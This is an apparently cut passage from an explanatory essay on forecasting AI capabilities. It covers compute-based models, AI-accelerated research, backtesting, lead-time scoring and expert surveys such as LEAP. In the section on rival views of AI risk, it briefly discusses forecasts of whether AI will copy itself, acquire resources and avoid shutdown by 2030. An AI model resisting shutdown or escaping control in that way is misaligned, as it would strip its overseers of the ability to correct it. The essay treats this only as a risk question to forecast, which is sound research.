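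Anthropic has begun to respond, though only slightly. In September 2026, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities. He was reacting at least partly to progress that had already happened, since his first reason is how fast AI had advanced since the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies do.

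Anthropic has so far committed to waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If the company trained such a model every three months, its researchers could not use the newest one for this research about 15 percent of the time, and they could still use the previous one.

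Forecasters can allow for such reactions if they know how strong they are. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability *p* then lowers the chance by 0.3*p*, because more alarming forecasts lead to stricter regulation. A forecast that takes this into account must satisfy:

*p* = 0.5 − 0.3*p*

Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening if no forecast is published, and publishing a probability p lowers that chance by 0.3p. The forecast that is still correct after publication is 38 percent. If publication instead attracts investment and raises the chance by 0.3p, the correct forecast is 71 percent. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore publish very different probabilities because they expect different reactions, and nobody has measured which reaction is stronger.

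A record of short-range forecasts does little to settle this. Passing laws and building data centres takes years, while a forecast of next year's benchmark scores mostly concerns models that companies are already developing. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026 mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo expects politics to influence AI increasingly. If that is right, good technical forecasters have earned their reputations on technical questions, which are the easier part of the problem.

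### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback from one solar cycle to the next tends to limit how strong cycles become, but when AI does AI research, feedback could make the growth of AI capabilities accelerate.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a quantity that determines the result in many models:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

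Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach the same performance. If AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In a simple mathematical model of this process, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

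| *r* | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 121 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 35 months |

The two cases differ by two months after about a year, and the difference later grows to more than seven years. An early test would need very precise measurements to tell them apart, and it could not begin until AI was doing most of the research.

Estimates of *r* from past progress may also be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies greatly increased their computing power after discovering them. With fixed hardware, the same discoveries would have helped less. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers in which correcting for this reduces an apparent threefold gain in efficiency to 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses the real correction is also small, but AI companies have not published the data needed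 to check.

Outsiders have little access to direct evidence of the feedback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

### Advantages of forecasting AI

AI forecasters find out much sooner when they are wrong. A solar forecaster sees one maximum about every 11 years, while AI companies release new leading models several times a year. Cotra's forecast of task length for the end of 2026 looked too low within two months, which left time to revise it.

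Forecasters can also compare several measures, including benchmark scores, pretraining loss, the length of tasks AI can complete, and revenue. If all of them start improving faster at the same time, a fault in one test is an unlikely explanation. But agreement between measures does not make a long-range forecast reliable, because the same unexpected change can affect them all.

Research on other technologies shows that different forecasting methods can make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on how much of a product the industry has made. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were both too high or both too low, by similar amounts. The various signs of a weak Cycle 25 had the same flaw, because they partly reflected a single weak polar field.

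The physical resources behind AI are easier to see in advance. Companies announce investments and build data centres over several years, so forecasters know something about future computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and predictions of specific years for AGI as weak ones. It also warns that computing power is necessary for progress but not sufficient.

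It is harder to see how companies divide their computing power between training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this split, along with the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic expects both figures to shift if AI developers agree to slow down, so forecasters could not use even these measurements to predict the effect of such an agreement.

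### Planned compute as a precursor

Computing power, or compute, is the closest thing AI forecasters have to the Sun's polar field. Developers need it to train models, and they plan for it years ahead. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a forecast. They assume that new algorithms come from experiments limited by compute, not by the amount of human or AI labour. Under their other assumptions, this gives:

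future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length / past growth in compute)

If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of task length also grows half as fast. OpenAI's projections implied that its compute would grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

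Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this argument on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, developers used essentially the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, but the increase weakened for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive. The evidence supports the claim that more compute helps when algorithms stay the same, but does not show whether compute also determines how fast algorithms improve.

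The historical trend also cannot show whether growth in compute causes growth in task length. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that do so will appear proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one causes the other. A test would need periods in which compute grew at clearly different rates. Solar forecasters had comparable variation because the polar field was twice as strong at some minima as at others, so they could check whether the next maximum changed with it. Nobody has yet tested the link between planned compute and later AI capabilities over repeated cases.

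Recent evidence suggests that much of the progress in AI comes from sources other than training compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A forecaster outside the company would therefore have had the wrong value for the precursor, training compute, and an uncertain link between it and capabilities. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the idea that experiments need compute even when the final training run uses relatively little.

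In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better model designs by training small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 per year from their model. The difference may partly reflect the small scale of the experiments, because some improvements only help in larger training runs. On either estimate, measuring compute alone would miss a large part of the progress.

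Results in the first year after the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues also contradicted it. Their model implied that task length would keep doubling roughly every seven months, because OpenAI planned to keep increasing its compute at about the past rate. The reported doubling time in late 2026 was 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from work-week tasks to month-long ones by mid-2027, before the expected slowdown in compute had begun. Actual compute may have exceeded OpenAI's plans, and METR has changed its tasks. But METR concluded that growth in compute did not explain the faster progress at Anthropic. AI's growing contribution to research could explain it, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

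Planned compute also differs from the polar field because it is only a plan. At solar minimum, the field that will produce the next cycle already exists. A company can cancel a data centre if investors lose confidence, or build more if a forecast persuades them that AGI is near. Data centres under construction are a firmer basis for a forecast, but only for the next few years.

### Which lessons carry over

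Counting independent cases matters even more for AI, because hundreds of benchmark results may all reflect the same few years of progress in language models. The scatter around one trend does not include the chance that the trend will change, so an AI forecaster who bases a margin of error on that scatter is likely to be overconfident, as many forecasters of Cycle 25 were.

One successful forecast based on planned compute would be encouraging, but it would not show how reliable the method is. The polar-field method, for example, succeeded with Cycle 24 but not with Cycle 25.

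Solar forecasters who know nothing about the next cycle can use the average of past cycles, but AI has no comparable average. The nearest substitute is to extend the current trend, and the result depends on which years the forecaster fits. Waiting for better data also helps AI forecasters less. By the fourth year of a solar cycle, a forecaster can usually predict its peak fairly well, but no stage of AI development is known to make later progress predictable.

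A failed solar forecast is evidence against the method or the data behind it. An AI forecast can also fail because governments and companies acted on it, even if the forecaster judged the technology correctly. Readers cannot tell from the outcome alone which happened, so forecasters have to record in advance what they expect people to do.

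## Testing AI capability forecasts at the lead times that matter

People who forecast AI capabilities can build a track record for long-range forecasts by publishing forecasts that outsiders can score, then scoring them separately at each lead time. These steps are simple, but each gives only part of the answer to whether short-range accuracy justifies long-range forecasts, and long-range forecasts take years to score.

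### Publishing forecasts that outsiders can score

A forecast needs an issue date, a precise question and a probability for each possible outcome. Many old long-range forecasts lack these, so Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* could draw few conclusions from them.

A forecast given as a single date leaves out much of what a scorer needs. In spring 2026, experts on a regular survey panel forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80 percent gives overall probabilities of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60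 percent by 2065. Someone who heard only "AGI by 2050" would probably assume an even chance. A full distribution also gives a probability for every year, so scorers can start checking it long before 2050.

The forecast should also name the version of the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system. Costa compared seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's task-length scale and found that the logarithm of the new score rose about 1.2 times as fast as the logarithm of the old one. A tenfold difference on the old scale is therefore about a sixteenfold difference on the new one. If a forecaster predicts a tenfold rise without naming the version, whether the forecast is scored as correct may depend on which version the scorer uses.

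Forecasters should keep old forecasts public beside the new ones. The Institute did this when it asked the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should average about zero over time, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly, but a single revision is very weak evidence of that.

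### Scoring each lead time separately

Suppose a forecaster uses a capability model to predict task length every month for four years. The table shows root-mean-square errors at four lead times, measured in doublings, so an error of 1 means a factor of two. All the numbers are invented. The trend baseline extends recent growth using a rule the forecaster fixed in advance.

| Lead time | Forecasts scored | Separate periods | Model error | Trend error | No-change error | Skill against trend | Skill against no change |
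|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 12 months | 36 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 24 months | 24 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 36 months | 12 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 9.0 | −0.21 | 0.87 |

The skill scores against the trend average 0.49 over all 114 forecasts, but most of those forecasts are for six or 12 months ahead, where the model does well. At 24 months it is no better than the trend. At 36 months it is slightly worse, with an error of a factor of about 10, equivalent to 13 months of growth at a four-month doubling time. This weakness doesn't show in the comparison with no change, because almost any forecast of rapid growth would beat that baseline.

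The overall score also depends on the method of averaging. If the forecaster pools all the squared errors before calculating the score, skill against the trend falls from 0.49 to 0.04, because the large long-range errors count for more. Publishing each row separately avoids having to choose between the two figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting systems, similarly warns that an aggregate score can hide failures at particular lead times.

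The 12 forecasts at 36 months all overlap within the same four years, so they provide only one separate three-year test. The negative score is therefore weak evidence that the model is worse than the trend, but the table contains no evidence that it is better. Even separate periods may not be independent if the same change in training methods affected several of them.

### Rerunning models from past dates

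Rolling-origin tests, like those of the sunspot models, can score long-range forecasts without years of waiting. For AI, the forecaster has to rebuild the forecasting model for each past date, using only the benchmark results and test versions that existed then.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score. The paper used one of these two-step methods to forecast that the best AI agents would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent.

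The forecasters had warned that their forecast might be too low because it did not account for models using more computing power per question, but it was 6 points too high. The backtest also used a general leaderboard, while the forecast was for software agents, so even a perfect backtest would have been indirect evidence.

Reruns can show how a method would have handled past changes in AI, but not how it will handle future ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a common scale. It reports that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters had very little data on such models that month, so rerunning a forecast from then tests whether the method could handle this one change.

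Past data may also not be enough to choose between competing models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's results equally well, although their forecasts differ greatly.

AI systems that make forecasts are harder to test on past events, because their training data may include the answers. Testers need questions whose answers became known after the training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the period these questions can come from is shrinking as developers use more recent data and release models more often. Backtests of the newest systems therefore cover shorter lead times, and success at those lead times may not carry over to longer ones.

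### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong predictions

A capability forecast can fail because the forecaster assumed the wrong amount of computing power or research effort, or because the model misjudged what those inputs would achieve. To tell these errors apart, the forecaster has to record the assumed inputs at the start. Once the actual inputs are known, a scorer can rerun the original model with them:

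total error = (forecast − rerun with actual inputs) + (rerun with actual inputs − outcome)

The first part is the error from the inputs, and the second is the error in the predicted capability. Suppose a model predicts that task length doubles once for each doubling of compute and once more for each doubling of research effort. The table shows an invented result after two years, measured in doublings.

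| | Compute | Research effort | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rerun with actual inputs | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Outcome | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The forecast of task length was exactly right, but only because two errors, each of two doublings, cancelled out, much as errors did in Mitchell's 1970 climate projection. If the forecaster predicts compute correctly next time, the task-length forecast may well be too low.

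For AI, the necessary data are scarce. Costa found only seven systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR task-length horizon. Research effort is even harder to handle as an input, because AI does a growing share of the research. A model that underestimates AI's abilities will also underestimate how much research AI does, so rerunning it with the actual research effort would count part of its mistake about capabilities as an input error. Recording human and AI research effort separately would reduce this problem but not remove it.

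Some forecasters already publish forecasts under several conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading AI models predict AI capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, at lead times from months to decades. In September 2026 their median forecast for the best score on Epoch AI's capability index six months later was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by 42 percent, from 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. Anyone can check the capability forecast in March 2027, but the link between capability and catastrophe will still be untested.

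Conditional forecasts may also require a skill that ordinary forecasts do not measure. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A conditional forecast also may not describe cause and effect. If a forecaster expects faster progress in a world where compute doubles, the reason may be the compute itself, or the promising results that persuaded companies to buy it. The Institute is studying this difference with a strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

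### Questions that rival views disagree about

People with opposing long-range views often agree about the next few years, so the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring views of AI risk closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

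The groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

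Participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each, they gave the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it did not happen, from the rule:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(event) × *P*(catastrophe if event) + *P*(no event) × *P*(catastrophe if no event)

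In one example, a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. If the person's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent after such an event, it has to fall to 15.7 percent if the event doesn't happen, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. This question would be fairly informative, similar to the best ones for the worried group.

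A question helps resolve a disagreement between two people only if learning the answer would bring their estimates closer. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it did not. Their whole disagreement is then about whether AI will transform the economy by 2030, and learning the answer would almost eliminate the gap between their estimates.

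No real question came close to that. The best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. Questions on popular topics, such as faster economic growth and AI writing academic articles, were even less useful.

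Part of the reason is arithmetic, since someone who gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe cannot logically expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate above 1 percent. The researchers did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together, so the combined effect could be larger.

Better capability forecasts would also leave much of this dispute unresolved. The median sceptic and the median worried participant gave similar chances, 90 and 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the more accurate group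 should then be trusted about 2100.

Disputes about dates may be easier to test, because forecasters can calculate when their predictions will differ enough to tell apart. If one forecaster expects task length to double every seven months and another every four, the ratio between their forecasts doubles about every nine months. METR notes that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the forecasts must differ by a factor of four before those margins stop overlapping. That takes about 19 months, and may take longer now that the margins are wider.

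### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month for three years. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists as experts, and also 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 of the experts.

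Many questions cover several dates, so the Institute will be able to compare the same people's accuracy at different lead times. Participants also explain their answers, which helps show why they disagree. The fourth survey covered AI's effect on AI research.

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons. Experts' forecasts differed little between professions. Only 7.8 percent of these comparisons were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5 percent. But forecasts differed widely between individual experts. A quarter of experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter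 gave 30 percent or less.

One early result also shows why the wording of a question matters. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. The Institute first reported the answer, 23 percent, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress. But someone who is 99 percent sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51 percent sure. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, which titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes in detail.

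The table compares some of LEAP's forecasts with outcomes from the Institute and from Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most expected about 4% | 5.7% |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts' median 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
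| FrontierMath largely solved by end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected it | Score of 94% by September 2026 |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts' median 60% | Apparently solved in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

The task-length forecast shows why a trend baseline is useful. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest task length at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. By the end of the year, it would reach 3.4 hours if it doubled every seven months and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. The median expert's forecast therefore matched the older, slower trend. Todd, also on the panel, predicted six hours. Todd's earlier forecasts had often fallen halfway between the slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 which would continue.

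These results suggest that the panel underestimated AI progress, but scoring forecasts early exaggerates the pattern. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but it could not yet have proved too high because progress still had time to reach it. The first row avoids this problem because its deadline has passed. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

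The table contains few independent cases. Two of its four rows are about mathematics, and one accepted proof is enough to settle the panel's forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 together. A simple count would score that one surprise three times. LEAP's planned three years will provide good evidence of accuracy one or two years ahead, but only initial evidence at three.

### Decisions before the scores arrive

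Forecasts published today cannot be scored at a three-year lead until December 2029, and testing forecasts over ten separate three-year periods would take 30 years. Preparing too early has drawbacks, but so does waiting, because an organisation that acts only on validated long-range forecasts is betting that much stronger AI will arrive late.

Planners without a reliable date can compare plans under several possible dates. The costs below are invented. "Partial preparation" means starting only the work that takes longest, such as training specialists.

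| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2034 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation now | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Partial preparation now | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Wait for validation | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Partial preparation is at most 15 worse than the best plan for the date AI arrives, while waiting could be 80 worse and full preparation 35 worse. Compared with waiting, partial preparation is 65 better if AI arrives in 2028 and 10 worse if it arrives in 2045. Waiting is better on average only if 2045 is more than 6.5 times as likely as 2028. A decision-maker can often judge whether it is without knowing the exact probabilities.

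The result depends on the downsides of preparing early and of waiting, which are also uncertain. If early preparation includes something harmful or hard to reverse, such as a badly designed law, waiting looks better. An organisation needs less confidence in the forecast to take steps it can easily undo.

The range of dates should reflect past errors at the same lead time, or be a wide guess if there is no record of such errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* points out that overestimating or underestimating task length by a factor of ten would shift the arrival date by only about two years on the long-run trend. A plan that works for dates up to two years before or after the central date can therefore tolerate a large measurement error, but it may still fail if the growth rate changes.

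Regular updates help for the same reason NOAA's monthly forecasts did in Cycle 25. An organisation can review its plans every six months and decide in advance which results would make it prepare faster or more slowly. A fixed schedule makes the organisation less likely to overreact to one striking result or ignore a gradual change. But an update helps only if it comes early enough to finish the remaining preparations.

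People with very different forecasts may still support the same plan. One sceptic in the Institute's study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant thought a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25 percent chance. People are likely to agree more easily on cheap measures, such as better monitoring, than on halting AI development, where the size of the risk matters more.
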